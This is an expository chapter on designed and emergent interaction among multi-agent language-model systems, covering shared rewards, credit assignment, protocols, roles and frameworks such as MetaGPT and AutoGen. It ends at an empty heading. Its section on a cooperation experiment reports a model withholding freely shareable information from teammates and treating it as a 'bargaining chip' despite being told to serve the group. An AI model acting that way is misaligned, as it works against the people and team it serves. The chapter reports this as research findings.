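# Designed and emergent interaction in multi-agent language-model systems

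## What the designer fixes and what agents decide

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue text. Given a prompt, it produces an answer and stops. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with tools and memory, so it can open a file, change a line, run a test and use the result to choose its next step. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as the model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that writes each prompt, runs the tools and keeps the record of past steps. Explaining why an agent did something therefore requires looking at the harness as well as the model. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviours such as negotiation and deception rarely come from the model alone, and also depend on the memory, tools, incentives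 and other agents around it.

A multi-agent system is several agents in one environment whose actions affect each other. The idea is decades older than language models. According to Wooldridge (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, researchers originally pictured a team of experts solving a problem that none of them could solve alone. They called this "cooperative distributed problem solving", and later widened the field to include all interactions between AI systems. They also used the word "agent" strictly. Payne (2013), in *COMP310 Multi-Agent Systems*, a university lecture course, explains that an object in ordinary programming runs whenever other code calls it, while an agent decides for itself whether to act on a request.

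Many LLM systems fall short of that standard. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that agents in most available tools cooperate because "the environment makes them cooperative". An orchestrator (a controlling program or model) hands out the work, a workflow fixes the order, or the harness pastes one agent's output into another's prompt. Theirs is a position paper that predates the systems of 2026, but the distinction between agents that work together and agents that a builder has connected still holds.

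An interaction structure is who interacts with whom, when, in what form, with what authority and for what payoff. The designed structure is the part that the builder fixes before the agents start. The emergent structure is the part that nobody specified and that arises from the agents' choices. "Choice" here means only that several actions were open to the agent and its output picked one.

Training makes emergence harder to define. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that when agents in a simulation settle on a norm, it can be unclear whether the norm arose from their interactions or whether the models retrieved it from what they had learned in training. Their example is Project Sid, a simulation in which up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft took up trades such as farmer, miner and guard. Nobody scripted those trades, but the models' training data surely included many descriptions of villages.

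Interaction is voluntary when an agent can choose whether, with whom and how to interact, and the designer imposes no penalty for declining. An agent that ignores a colleague's note about a bug may waste an hour, but that loss comes from the task. If the designer lowers the agent's score for not replying, that is an imposed penalty. This distinction is not always clear, because the designer usually writes the task too. For example, if the designer gives two agents half of a calculation each, either can refuse to share its half, but it will then fail the task.

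### Five separate questions

For any system of agents one can ask:

1. Must the agents interact at all?
2. With whom?
3. In what form?
4. In what role?
5. For whose payoff?

A builder can answer any one of these questions and leave the others open. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) demonstrates this with a network of computers that share out tasks by bidding. A node with a task announces it in a message with set slots for the type of task, who may bid, what a bid must contain, and the deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements they have received, then bid on one or wait for something better. The announcing node ranks the bids and awards the contract. In Smith's worked example, sensor stations look for the nearest processor to report to, while each processor looks for a spread of sensors that covers its area. The two sides use different criteria and reach a match by mutual selection.

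Smith fixed the form of every message but left partners and roles open. Any node could manage one task while acting as the contractor on another. One large difference from LLM agents is that Smith's nodes ranked tasks and bids with procedures that a programmer had supplied for each type of task, so the designer still made those decisions indirectly.

A strict protocol can still let an agent refuse a request. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), a standards body, specified how one agent asks another to do something. The other agent answers "refuse" or "agree", and if it agrees, it later reports a failure or a result. LLM agents mostly talk in plain language instead of using such message types. This makes them flexible, but Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) note in *Contemporary Agent Technology* that it also brings back the ambiguity that the designers of formal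 languages had tried to keep out.

The designer can also fix either the form of the interaction or the payoff without fixing the other. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), agents debate under a set protocol, but they have no reward to maximise and nobody tells them to agree or persuade. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a method for training several LLM agents together, gives the group one reward for success or failure, but the order in which agents act can change during the run, for instance because a planner model picks the agent for each step.

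Calling a whole system "free" or "designed" is not very informative, because designers can fix some parts of the interaction and leave others to the agents. Their control over each part is also a matter of degree, partly because their tools differ in strength. They can write code that makes an action impossible, or use the prompt to instruct the agent not to take it, which leaves the action possible. They can also set payoffs that make one option worth more than another without forbidding either.

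The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues makes much the same distinction. One chapter covers role-based interaction, where every agent gets a persona, an objective and an interaction protocol. The next covers open-ended simulation, where researchers put agents into an environment without roles and watch what social structure appears. The textbook treats the difference as a matter of degree, and its examples support this. AgentVerse is a role-based system with four set stages, from recruiting experts to evaluating the result, but its agents also offered each other help that the design did not call for. Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants, is closer to open-ended simulation. A user's prompt started its best-known event, a Valentine's Day party, though the agents handled the invitations and mostly turned up on time.

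The textbook also sorts collaboration along five dimensions from an earlier survey: the actors, the type of interaction, the structure, the strategy and the coordination protocol. None of these covers whether an agent may refuse to collaborate. This omission matters because collaboration can be compulsory even in a peer-to-peer, loosely scripted system.

### Three agents, one code base

Suppose a builder wants three agents to repair one code base with forty failing tests. The builder can set this up in at least four ways.

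With a **shared reward**, all three agents receive the same score, which is the share of tests that pass at the end. Nobody tells them who should talk to whom. An agent can decline any message, review or piece of work, but it cannot opt out of the shared score. That score falls when a colleague breaks something and rises when a colleague fixes something, even if the two never interacted. Refusing useful help therefore lowers an agent's own score, because of the reward the builder chose. If the builder also trains the agents on the score, such refusals will tend to become rarer.

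In a **fixed pipeline**, the harness calls the agents in a set order and puts each one's output into the next one's prompt. For example, one agent finds a bug and writes a report, the next turns the report into a patch, and the last runs the tests and sends back a verdict. Each agent decides what its message says but can refuse almost nothing about the interaction. The patch-writer can write a bad or empty patch, but the harness will still pass it on.

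With **assigned roles**, one agent leads, one programs and one reviews, and they may write to each other whenever they like. Each can decline or postpone a particular message, but it cannot decline its function. How strictly this is enforced depends on how the designer implements the role. The programmer cannot start reviewing if only the reviewer has permission to merge changes, but it can if the role is just a sentence in the prompt.

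When agents have **only a shared repository and an optional forum**, each agent can change the code and gets credit for the bugs it fixes itself, and the prompt mentions that the forum exists. Each agent decides whether to read the forum, post on it, help others, ask for help or divide up the work. But it cannot opt out of the shared repository, where other agents change the code it is working on and two changes will eventually conflict.

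| | Shared reward | Fixed pipeline | Assigned roles | Repository and forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must they interact? | No rule, but payoffs tie them together | Yes | Yes, where the role demands it | Only through the code |
| With whom? | Open | Fixed | Partly fixed, by authority | Open |
| In what form? | Open | Fixed | Mostly open | Open on the forum, fixed for code changes |
| In what role? | Open | Fixed by place in the sequence | Fixed | Open |
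| For whose payoff? | The group's | Left open | Left open | Each agent's own |

Some entries read "left open" because a pipeline or a set of roles can run with a shared reward, individual rewards or no reward. Builders often combine these devices.

Real systems don't fit the table neatly. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in one shared repository in early 2026. They had no orchestrator and no forum. Each agent picked its own next problem and claimed it by writing a small text file that served as a lock. If two agents claimed the same problem, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. The agents therefore decided what to work on, but Carlini set the locking rule and gave a few agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation. The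 agents also could not decide to stop, because the harness started a new session whenever one ended. The only exit Carlini reports happened when an agent accidentally killed the process that was running its own loop.

### Interaction, coordination, cooperation

Agents interact when something one of them does reaches another, even if it doesn't change the result. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic exercises and a single store for notes. Each agent's prompt presented the store as part of its own workspace, and no prompt mentioned other agents. In one run, two agents with unrelated exercises happened to save their answers under the same name, "eighth_term", and the later note replaced the earlier one. The agent that had saved 52 read back 77, remarked that the stored value was incorrect,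 and submitted 52.

The other two agents in that run each held half of a calculation. One could work out the number 34 and the other 39, and both had to report the product. Each saved its own number, checked the store again, found the number it was missing, and submitted 1326. The agents were coordinating, which means fitting one's actions to those of others. Payne defines coordination as managing the interdependencies between activities, and gives the example of two parties who want a resource they cannot share. Coordination does not require goodwill, since two rival agents that take turns on one test server are also coordinating.

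A common aim does not guarantee that agents will coordinate. When Carlini's agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which was in effect one giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini, rather than the agents, solved the problem with a test set-up that used an existing compiler for most of the files, so that different agents ran into different bugs.

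Cooperation is acting to benefit another when one could have acted otherwise, often at some loss to oneself. Payne defines it more loosely as working together as a team towards a shared goal, which would include agents in a pipeline that had no alternative. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tests a very simple case, in which agents need pieces of information that other agents hold, and a sender neither gains nor loses by sharing them. The experimenters told the agents to maximise the group's revenue, but some of the eight models still withheld information. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible performance and others stayed below 20%, though withholding was only one of two causes of the low scores.

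Yadav and colleagues found agents that withheld help even though they had no reason to. In the textbook, van Duijn and colleagues argue that nobody has a reason to defect in a game of pure cooperation, so any failure must come from a lack of skill at coordinating. Yadav and colleagues' finding suggests that this conclusion is too hasty, although the settings differ somewhat because helping also benefits the helper in a pure cooperation game.

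Agents can also coordinate without clearly cooperating, as the agents that arrived at 1326 did. When they saved their numbers, they had no sign that anyone else existed. One noted only that it would save an intermediate result because the other half "has not been supplied", which is hard to call acting for another's benefit.

### Being allowed to interact and being told to

The builder of the three repair agents could write in the prompt that the forum exists and that agents may use it, or could write "form teams". Two agents may end up fixing the parser together under either prompt, and the transcripts could look much the same. The agents themselves decided to work together if the prompt only let them use the forum, whereas the instruction to form teams means the builder decided that there would be teams, even if the agents may still choose their partners. An LLM agent is unlikely to treat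 that instruction as a suggestion, because developers train models, as La Malfa and colleagues put it, to respond to users' requests.

An optional forum can also be mandatory in practice, if it is the only place where an agent can get information it needs.

In much of the published work, coordination owes more to instructions than the word "emergent" suggests. Abrahamsson and colleagues review earlier experiments and find that agents usually know they have partners, and that their explicit task is often to coordinate. The experiment closest in mechanism to theirs is by Park and colleagues, who gave agents a shared directory and no roles, but told them that peers existed and that they should coordinate and share findings.

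A prompt can determine whether agents read each other's work even if it doesn't mention other agents. The prompts in the arithmetic experiment advised agents to check the workspace again before submitting. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed this advice, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from reading each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs to doing so in 1 of 50. A builder could easily include or omit such ordinary advice without considering how it affects the group.

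## Shared rewards

When the three repair agents share a score, they can still choose their partners, messages and roles, but the score strongly influences those choices.

### One payoff for everyone

In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm lets an agent act, scores the result with a number called a reward, and adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. The standard model of a group of agents that share a single reward is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *LangMARL* (2026), a method for improving teams of LLM agents, defines it as follows.

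There are N agents in an environment whose state is s. Agent i sees only its own observation oᵢ, and its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) gives the probability of each action aᵢ. The state and all the actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Every agent then receives the same number:

r = R(s, a₁, …, a_N)

Training looks for the set of policies with the highest expected total of r over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) explains that an LLM agent's observation is typically a prompt and its actions are its responses. Possible actions include sending another agent a message or ignoring it.

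When all N agents share a single reward function R, anything that raises one agent's reward raises everyone's by the same amount, so the same outcome is best for all of them. If each agent had its own function, R₁ to R_N, the best outcome could differ between agents, and one could gain at another's expense.

Agents can share a payoff and still not know how to coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also quit for a small reward. The light would earn them the full 10 points if they had agreed whether "on" means cat or dog, but they never have. With an unfamiliar partner,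 the best choice is therefore to remove the wall, which guarantees 5 points.

In one episode, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted that neither code was better but used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated "on" as naturally meaning dog. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average. In seven of nine such games, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast also failed often when they played with copies of themselves.

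Results from more recent models are mixed. Hayler and colleagues found that more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had. Giving both players the same written principles for dealing with unfamiliar partners did help, and they then consistently took the safe 5 points. The experimenters therefore had to add some designed structure even though the players' interests were identical.

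### Sharing part of the reward

A designer can also share only part of the reward. The best-known example is OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the degree of sharing "team spirit". If agent i earns rᵢ by itself, and t is the team spirit, its final reward is

r′ᵢ = (1 − t) rᵢ + t · mean(r)

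where mean(r) is the average over the five agents. At t = 0 each agent keeps what it earns, and at t = 1 all five receive the average.

Suppose one of five agents has a 0.4 chance of succeeding at its own task, and each of the other four has a 0.2 chance. The first agent could give up its task and help the others, which would raise each of their chances to 0.35. Each success is worth 1.

Without the sacrifice, the expected number of successes is 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.2. With it, the expected number rises to 4 × 0.35 = 1.4. An agent with a fully shared reward should therefore make the sacrifice, while an agent with an individual reward should not, because it would lose its own 0.4 expected successes and gain nothing.

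Under the mixture, the agent loses 0.4 of its own reward, weighted by 1 − t. The group average rises from 0.24 to 0.28, and that gain of 0.04 is weighted by t. The sacrifice therefore pays only if

0.04 t > 0.4 (1 − t)

which means that t must exceed about 0.91. An agent with a reward that is 90% shared would still look after itself. The threshold is this high because the agent bears the whole loss but gets only a fifth of the group's net gain. In a larger team with the same net gain, it would be higher still.

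OpenAI's developers eventually wanted t = 1, because they cared about the team's success. But they found that a lower value worked better early in training, when each agent still had to learn the basics of fighting. This happens because of a problem that affects every system with a common reward.

### Credit assignment and free riding

The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of determining which actions led to a reward. It exists even for a single agent, since a long game contains many moves. A shared reward makes it harder because it doesn't show whose moves mattered. If one agent in a team of five plays badly but the team wins, the algorithm will reinforce that agent's bad moves along with its teammates' good ones.

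*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes training agents for a sports video game by giving whole teams the same rewards and penalties. The developers warned that their agents were "susceptible to superstition", because an agent's reward could depend on events it had no part in. They used more data for each update so that coincidences would average out.

Giving every agent the average reward makes one agent's improvement harder to detect. Suppose n agents' results vary independently and by the same amount, and one agent improves. The shared reward rises by only 1/n of the improvement, while its random variation shrinks only to 1/√n of an individual reward's. The algorithm therefore needs roughly n times as many runs to detect the improvement as it would with individual rewards, or five times as many for OpenAI Five.

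Enough training data can often overcome the difficulty of credit assignment. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI's developers removed all the intermediate rewards and scored the agents only on whether they won or lost. The agents still learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, but they needed far more training.

A common reward also goes to agents that contribute nothing, which makes free riding possible. In the pure model, an agent gains nothing by free riding, because staying idle when its work would raise R lowers its own reward. It can gain if working carries a penalty that the others don't share. Suppose a designer penalizes each of five agents for the text it generates. One agent could do extra work that adds 0.2 to a total that all five split equally, but it would incur a penalty of 0.1. It would get back only 0.04, so it should stay idle, even though the group would gain from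 the work. Public goods games work the same way. If the designer splits the penalties equally too, the agent loses only 0.02 and should do the work.

Training can also produce idle agents even when effort carries no penalty. An agent on a strong team will often receive a high reward after doing nothing, and a noisy learning signal may take a long time to correct this.

### Training language models on a common result

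Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models that learn in training how to divide up work and avoid interfering with each other would replace hard-coded roles for LLM agents. A simple way to train a team like this is to score only its final result.

Many of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The team attempts a task N times, and attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes

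Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the N attempts and σ is their standard deviation. This number, the advantage, is positive for attempts that went better than average. The algorithm makes everything the agents wrote in those attempts more likely, and everything in the below-average attempts less likely. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a multi-agent version called MAGRPO, in which every agent's update likewise uses the same team-level advantage.

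*Dr. MAS*, the method from February 2026 that gives a team one reward for success or failure, addresses a fault in this procedure. Agents with different jobs don't act equally often, or in the same attempts. In the search system that its developers trained, a verifier calls a search agent if the team needs more evidence and an answer agent if it doesn't. The search agent may therefore work mostly on attempts that are going badly, which makes the average over all attempts the wrong baseline for judging it.

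Suppose a team attempts a question eight times and succeeds seven times. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The search agent acted once in the failed attempt and once in a successful one. GRPO gives those two actions advantages of about −2.6 and +0.4. Normalizing by the search agent's own mean and standard deviation, both 0.5, would give −1 and +1.

The general result is that the expected squared size of agent k's update grows with the factor

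(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation over the steps at which agent k was active. There is also a correction term, which the developers argue is usually small. In the example the factor is about 3.6. Over a long training run, such mismatches cause sudden spikes in the size of the updates, and a very large update can wreck what the model had learned. The remedy is to replace μ and σ with μₖ and σₖ for each agent, which brings the factor down to 1.

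The developers compared the two versions on mathematics, with a solver and a verifier, and on questions that required searching. They used small open models from the Qwen family, and either gave all agents one set of weights or trained a separate copy for each. Average scores in mathematics rose by between 2 and 5 percentage points. In search, three of the four set-ups gained between 1 and 2.4 points, while the fourth rose from 28.0 to 43.8. The reported overall relative improvement of 15.2% in search therefore comes mostly from one set-up.

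In that set-up, separately trained 7-billion-parameter models learned under plain GRPO to stop calling the search agent. The developers attribute this to unstable updates, although someone who saw only the finished team might conclude that the verifier preferred to work without the search agent. After the developers changed the normalisation, the team used search successfully, but it scored only slightly better than a single agent trained with GRPO, which reached 42.1.

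Normalising by agent changes the scale of the updates but does not solve credit assignment, as the developers acknowledge. If the search agent finds the right document and the answer agent misreads it, the algorithm still discourages the search.

### Paying for useful messages

Another approach is to reward each message for its contribution to the team. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called CoSIR, which relies on an artificial task where a program can calculate exactly how useful a piece of information is.

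Two to four agents have to pick the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or +1, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent sees only part of the table, so the agents have to tell each other ratings or ask for them. After each message, the program works out the probability P that each agent should assign to the truly best option, given the ratings it has seen or heard. It then computes the "team surprisal":

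Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ P(best option | what agent i knows)

A lower number means the team is closer to the right answer. A message's basic value is the amount by which it lowers Φ. For example, if a rating raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each listener's surprisal falls by one bit, so the message is worth two bits. If the listeners already knew the rating, the message is worth nothing.

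Further rules prevent obvious ways of gaming the reward. A rating earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker had grounds for it. Invented ratings earn no positive reward, even if they happen to be true, and carry an extra penalty. Every rating also carries a small penalty, which discourages repetition. A request earns a reward based on how much a truthful answer would help. The program also scores agents' private answers on whether they make good use of what the agent has heard.

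Each agent receives credit for its own messages, depending on what those messages do for its teammates, so the reward is no longer common in the strict sense. An agent that leaves an answerable request unanswered is also penalized 0.10 each time it speaks, so helping in this training environment is not fully voluntary.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way and then tested them on seven other collaborative tasks, including puzzles, mathematics problems and questions whose evidence was spread over several documents. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same environment but rewarded only the team's final result.

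| Model | Average gain, final result only | Average gain, CoSIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The gains are in percentage points per task over the untrained model. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but all three models improved on all seven tasks with CoSIR. This suggests that a common reward is weak in large part because it doesn't single out the useful messages.

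The models' behaviour also changed. On one task, Qwen3-8B disclosed 74.3% of its private facts, up from 68.5%. Across three tasks and all three models, the share of conversations in which an agent ignored a colleague's input fell from 26.3% to 22.8%. The share in which an agent withheld information barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%, even though the reward directly targeted sharing. Agents can disclose more facts overall and still hold some back in as many conversations as before.

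### Telling agents to serve the group

Training on a reward changes the model itself, whereas an instruction to serve the group is only text in the prompt, which the model may follow well or badly. A payoff described in the prompt is also only text unless someone trains the model on it. In the cat-and-dog game, for instance, nobody trained the players on their points.

The distinction matters for *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, the April 2026 experiment in which some models withheld information they could have shared for free. The prompt told agents to maximise the group's revenue, but they had no shared reward. The same prompt showed a board of every agent's individual revenue, with the agent's own line marked "YOU".

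Ten copies of one model played for 20 rounds. There were 100 pieces of information, and each agent always had two tasks that needed four pieces each. An agent earned $10,000 for each completed task it submitted. A public directory listed who held what, messages were free and unlimited, and an agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. The best strategy was therefore for agents to ask for everything they needed, send whatever others asked for, and submit each task as soon as they could. A program that did this completed 204 tasks on average.

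OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, or 17% of that, while the smaller o3-mini completed 103, or 50%. Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between a model's general ability and its performance here, although eight models are too few to rule one out.

A low score could mean that agents were unwilling to help or that they were bad at the task. To separate the two, the experimenters automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent every necessary request and the agents decided whether to answer, so low scores were meant to show unwillingness. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, but the agents had to ask for the right things and submit their tasks, so low scores would show incompetence.

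| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was bad at making them. The opposite was true of o3, which did almost perfectly when the system answered its copies' requests and very badly when the copies had to answer each other. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini understood the task but chose not to help, or at least failed to.

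The evidence for this is strongest for o3. The agents wrote down private thoughts each round, and 39% of o3's contained phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. o3 wrote that one piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The rules gave o3 no reason to bargain, since refusing to share could not raise its revenue unless other agents made their help conditional on o3's help.

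The evidence is much weaker for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of its thoughts contained such phrases, and automating requests cut its output by two thirds, which unwillingness to help would not easily explain on its own. The model may have struggled with the number of messages, which rose from about 4 to 23 per completed task.

The test also doesn't fully isolate willingness, because agents still had to submit their own tasks when requests were automated. In that condition, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it had every piece, and o3-mini submitted 61%. Refusals can also have a disproportionate effect. o3 answered about 62% of requests, but if each of four pieces has an independent 62% chance of arriving, all four arrive only 15% of the time.

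The experimenters then tried three changes:

- **Spelling out the strategy.** They told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit at once. GPT-5-mini's output doubled and o3's rose by 83%.
- **A small bonus.** They paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. o3's output nearly tripled, to 100 tasks, which is still less than half of what the program achieved.
- **Hiding information.** They removed the revenue board, public system messages and the agents' record of their own past thoughts. o3-mini improved by 29%, but Claude Sonnet 4 got 15% worse. Since they removed all three at once, it is unclear which of them mattered.

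None of these changes involved training. The bonus worked because o3 responded to a payoff described in its prompt, even though the same prompt already told it to maximise the group's revenue. All eight models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the experiment shows that an instruction to serve the group can have a much weaker effect than a payoff for doing so.

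### What an observer can infer

Suppose the agent in the earlier example gives up its 0.4 chance of success to help the other four. If the reward is fully shared, an observer can conclude that the agent is able to recognise a good trade and carry it out. The observer still can't tell whether the agent would help if it had something to lose, because an agent that only maximised its own reward would have done the same. At t = 0.5, the sacrifice would lower the agent's expected reward by 0.18, so helping would need another explanation, such as concern for the others, an instruction, a mistake or a habit from training.

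Habits from training are difficult to rule out as a cause of cooperation. Chen and colleagues' models shared more information on tasks that no longer rewarded sharing, because an earlier reward had taught them to share. An agent that cooperates without a shared reward may therefore have been trained with one, and removing the reward from a test does not undo the effects of that training. Whether this explains the July 2026 case is a question for later.

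Failures to cooperate are in one respect easier to interpret under a fully shared reward, because the agents have no conflict of interest. The likely causes are poor skills, the lack of a common convention, or a fault in training like the one that led a team to stop searching.

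## Fixed protocols and assigned roles

While a shared reward changes what an agent gains by helping, protocols and roles restrict what it can do, regardless of what it would gain.

### What the builder specifies

A protocol has four parts. The first is a graph of permitted messages, in which each agent is a point and an arrow runs from A to B if A may write to B. If every agent may write to every other, n agents have n(n − 1) arrows. If one of them is a coordinator and all messages pass through it, they have 2(n − 1). Five agents therefore have 20 arrows in the first case and 8 in the second. The second part is the turn order. The harness can call the agents in sequence, call them all at once, or let a model pick the next speaker. The third is the message format, which can range from free text to a document with required headings. The fourth is an ending rule, which determines when the exchange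 stops and how several outputs become one result, for instance by a vote or a coordinator's decision.

A role has four parts. The prompt describes the job, the tools determine what the agent can do (such as search the web or run code), and the permissions limit where it can use those tools. The fourth part, authority, is power over other agents, such as the power to reject their work.

The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) places role-based strategies and coordination protocols in separate dimensions, and builders can change either one alone. *SOEN-101* (2024) changes the protocol by running software-development agents under three procedures borrowed from human teams: waterfall (one phase after another), test-driven development and Scrum.

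In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulate a software company that splits a project into five subtasks. In each subtask, one agent gives instructions and another responds, until two successive edits leave the code unchanged or ten rounds have passed. Deleting the roles from all the prompts while keeping this procedure did more damage than any other change they tested. The share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, and an overall quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.22.

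It is less clear that specialisation caused the difference. One of the deleted roles included an instruction for the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces, and without it the programmer wrote command-line programs. That instruction is more about the product than about how to divide the work, and a single agent could have followed it too.

### A pipeline: MetaGPT

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, also simulated a software company, but their agents exchange documents instead of chatting. All documents go into a shared pool. As *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) explains, each role watches the pool for fixed types of message and acts only when one arrives. A project runs as follows:

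1. The Product Manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. It can decide what the document says, but it can't pass a trivial request straight to the Engineer.
2. The Architect receives the requirements and writes a list of files, data structures and interfaces. It can't start earlier. If the requirements contradict each other, it can't send them back, because the Product Manager isn't watching for designs.
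3. The Project Manager turns the design into a list of tasks. It can't write the code itself, and in the 2023 version there is only one Engineer by default, so it can't choose who does the work either.
4. The Engineer writes the code, tests it and fixes errors, with at most three retries. It can't renegotiate the design or ask for a fourth retry.
5. The QA Engineer writes and runs further tests, up to a set number of rounds. It can't decide that the program needs no testing.

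As in the pipeline of three repair agents, the agents choose little except the content of what they produce. If the Architect builds carefully on the Product Manager's work, that is little evidence of whether the Architect would have consulted the Product Manager by choice.

Hong and colleagues tested the roles by adding them to a lone Engineer. With all four roles, the programs' average score for how well they ran rose from 1 to 4 on a four-point scale, and the number of manual corrections fell from 10 to 2.5. The cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. But removing the Architect also removes the design document, so this test can't separate the effect of the role from that of the extra step. It also covered only two tasks.

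Published comparisons of the two simulated companies also conflict. Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev's 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. The two teams used different tasks and measures, and each found its own system superior, so I would not read much into either ranking.

An agent's job title doesn't determine whether it is in charge. In *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (2025), a waterfall process built inside MetaGPT has a Project Manager, but the Developer controls the order of execution.

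### A conversation: AutoGen

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is a more flexible framework in which developers define agents that send each other messages. By default, when an agent receives a message, the framework calls its reply function and returns the result to the sender. The agent can't stay silent or answer somebody else unless the developer has written a different function for it. The standard prompt tells an assistant to end the conversation by writing "TERMINATE" when all tasks are complete, though in principle it could write this at any time. The developer can also cap the number of replies, which ends the conversation regardless of what the agents write.

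In a group chat, a manager program repeatedly uses a model to pick the next speaker, collects that agent's message, and broadcasts it to all the agents. Because the model picks speakers during the run, part of the structure is emergent. But the agents don't control it, since none of them can interrupt, pass, or send a private message to another agent.

Wu and colleagues also built a stricter system for questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a supplier could no longer ship to one roastery. A Commander sends the question to a Writer, which returns code. The Commander runs the code only if a Safeguard approves it, and otherwise sends it back to the Writer. The Writer can't run the code itself or choose a more lenient checker. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, the separate agents detected unsafe code better than one agent that both wrote and checked it. Their F1 score, which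 reflects both missed dangers and false alarms, was 8% higher with GPT-4 and 35% higher with the weaker GPT-3.5.

Agents may break a rule that is stated but not enforced. In one chess program, a separate board agent checked every move and sent illegal ones back. When the developers removed it and just told the players to make legal moves, illegal moves disrupted the games.

### What communication standards leave open

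MetaGPT and AutoGen each connect agents within one system. Agents from different companies need a common standard. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, classify nine of these, which they selected in mid-2025, by asking five questions:

- Does the standard connect an agent to other agents, to tools and data, or to both?
- Does it carry conversation, structured data, or both?
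- Does it keep track of a session across several messages?
- How does an agent find a counterpart?
- Can the format of messages change?

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools. The agent must already know the tool's address, and the core protocol keeps no record of a session. Google's Agent2Agent connects agents to each other. Each agent describes itself on a standard "card" that others can look up in a registry. All seven agent-to-agent standards keep track of sessions and carry both text and structured data.

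An agent can only choose among the partners it can discover. Four of the nine standards need a known address and four offer a central registry. Only one, LMOS, also lets agents find each other without a central authority.

Two standards let the agents decide part of the protocol. Under Agora, agents start in ordinary language, negotiate a plain-text description of a better format, and then use that format. The format is emergent, although the negotiation procedure is designed. Sander and colleagues point out that this flexibility requires extra text and time.

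The five questions don't cover roles, authority, payoffs, or whether an agent may decline a request. Sander and colleagues considered a sixth question, about who may start a conversation, but dropped it partly because most standards handle this the same way, letting either side write during a session but only one side open it. They also found that privacy safeguards and policy enforcement were largely missing. A builder who adopts one of these standards still has to decide most of what determines whether interaction is voluntary.

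### When does a structure help?

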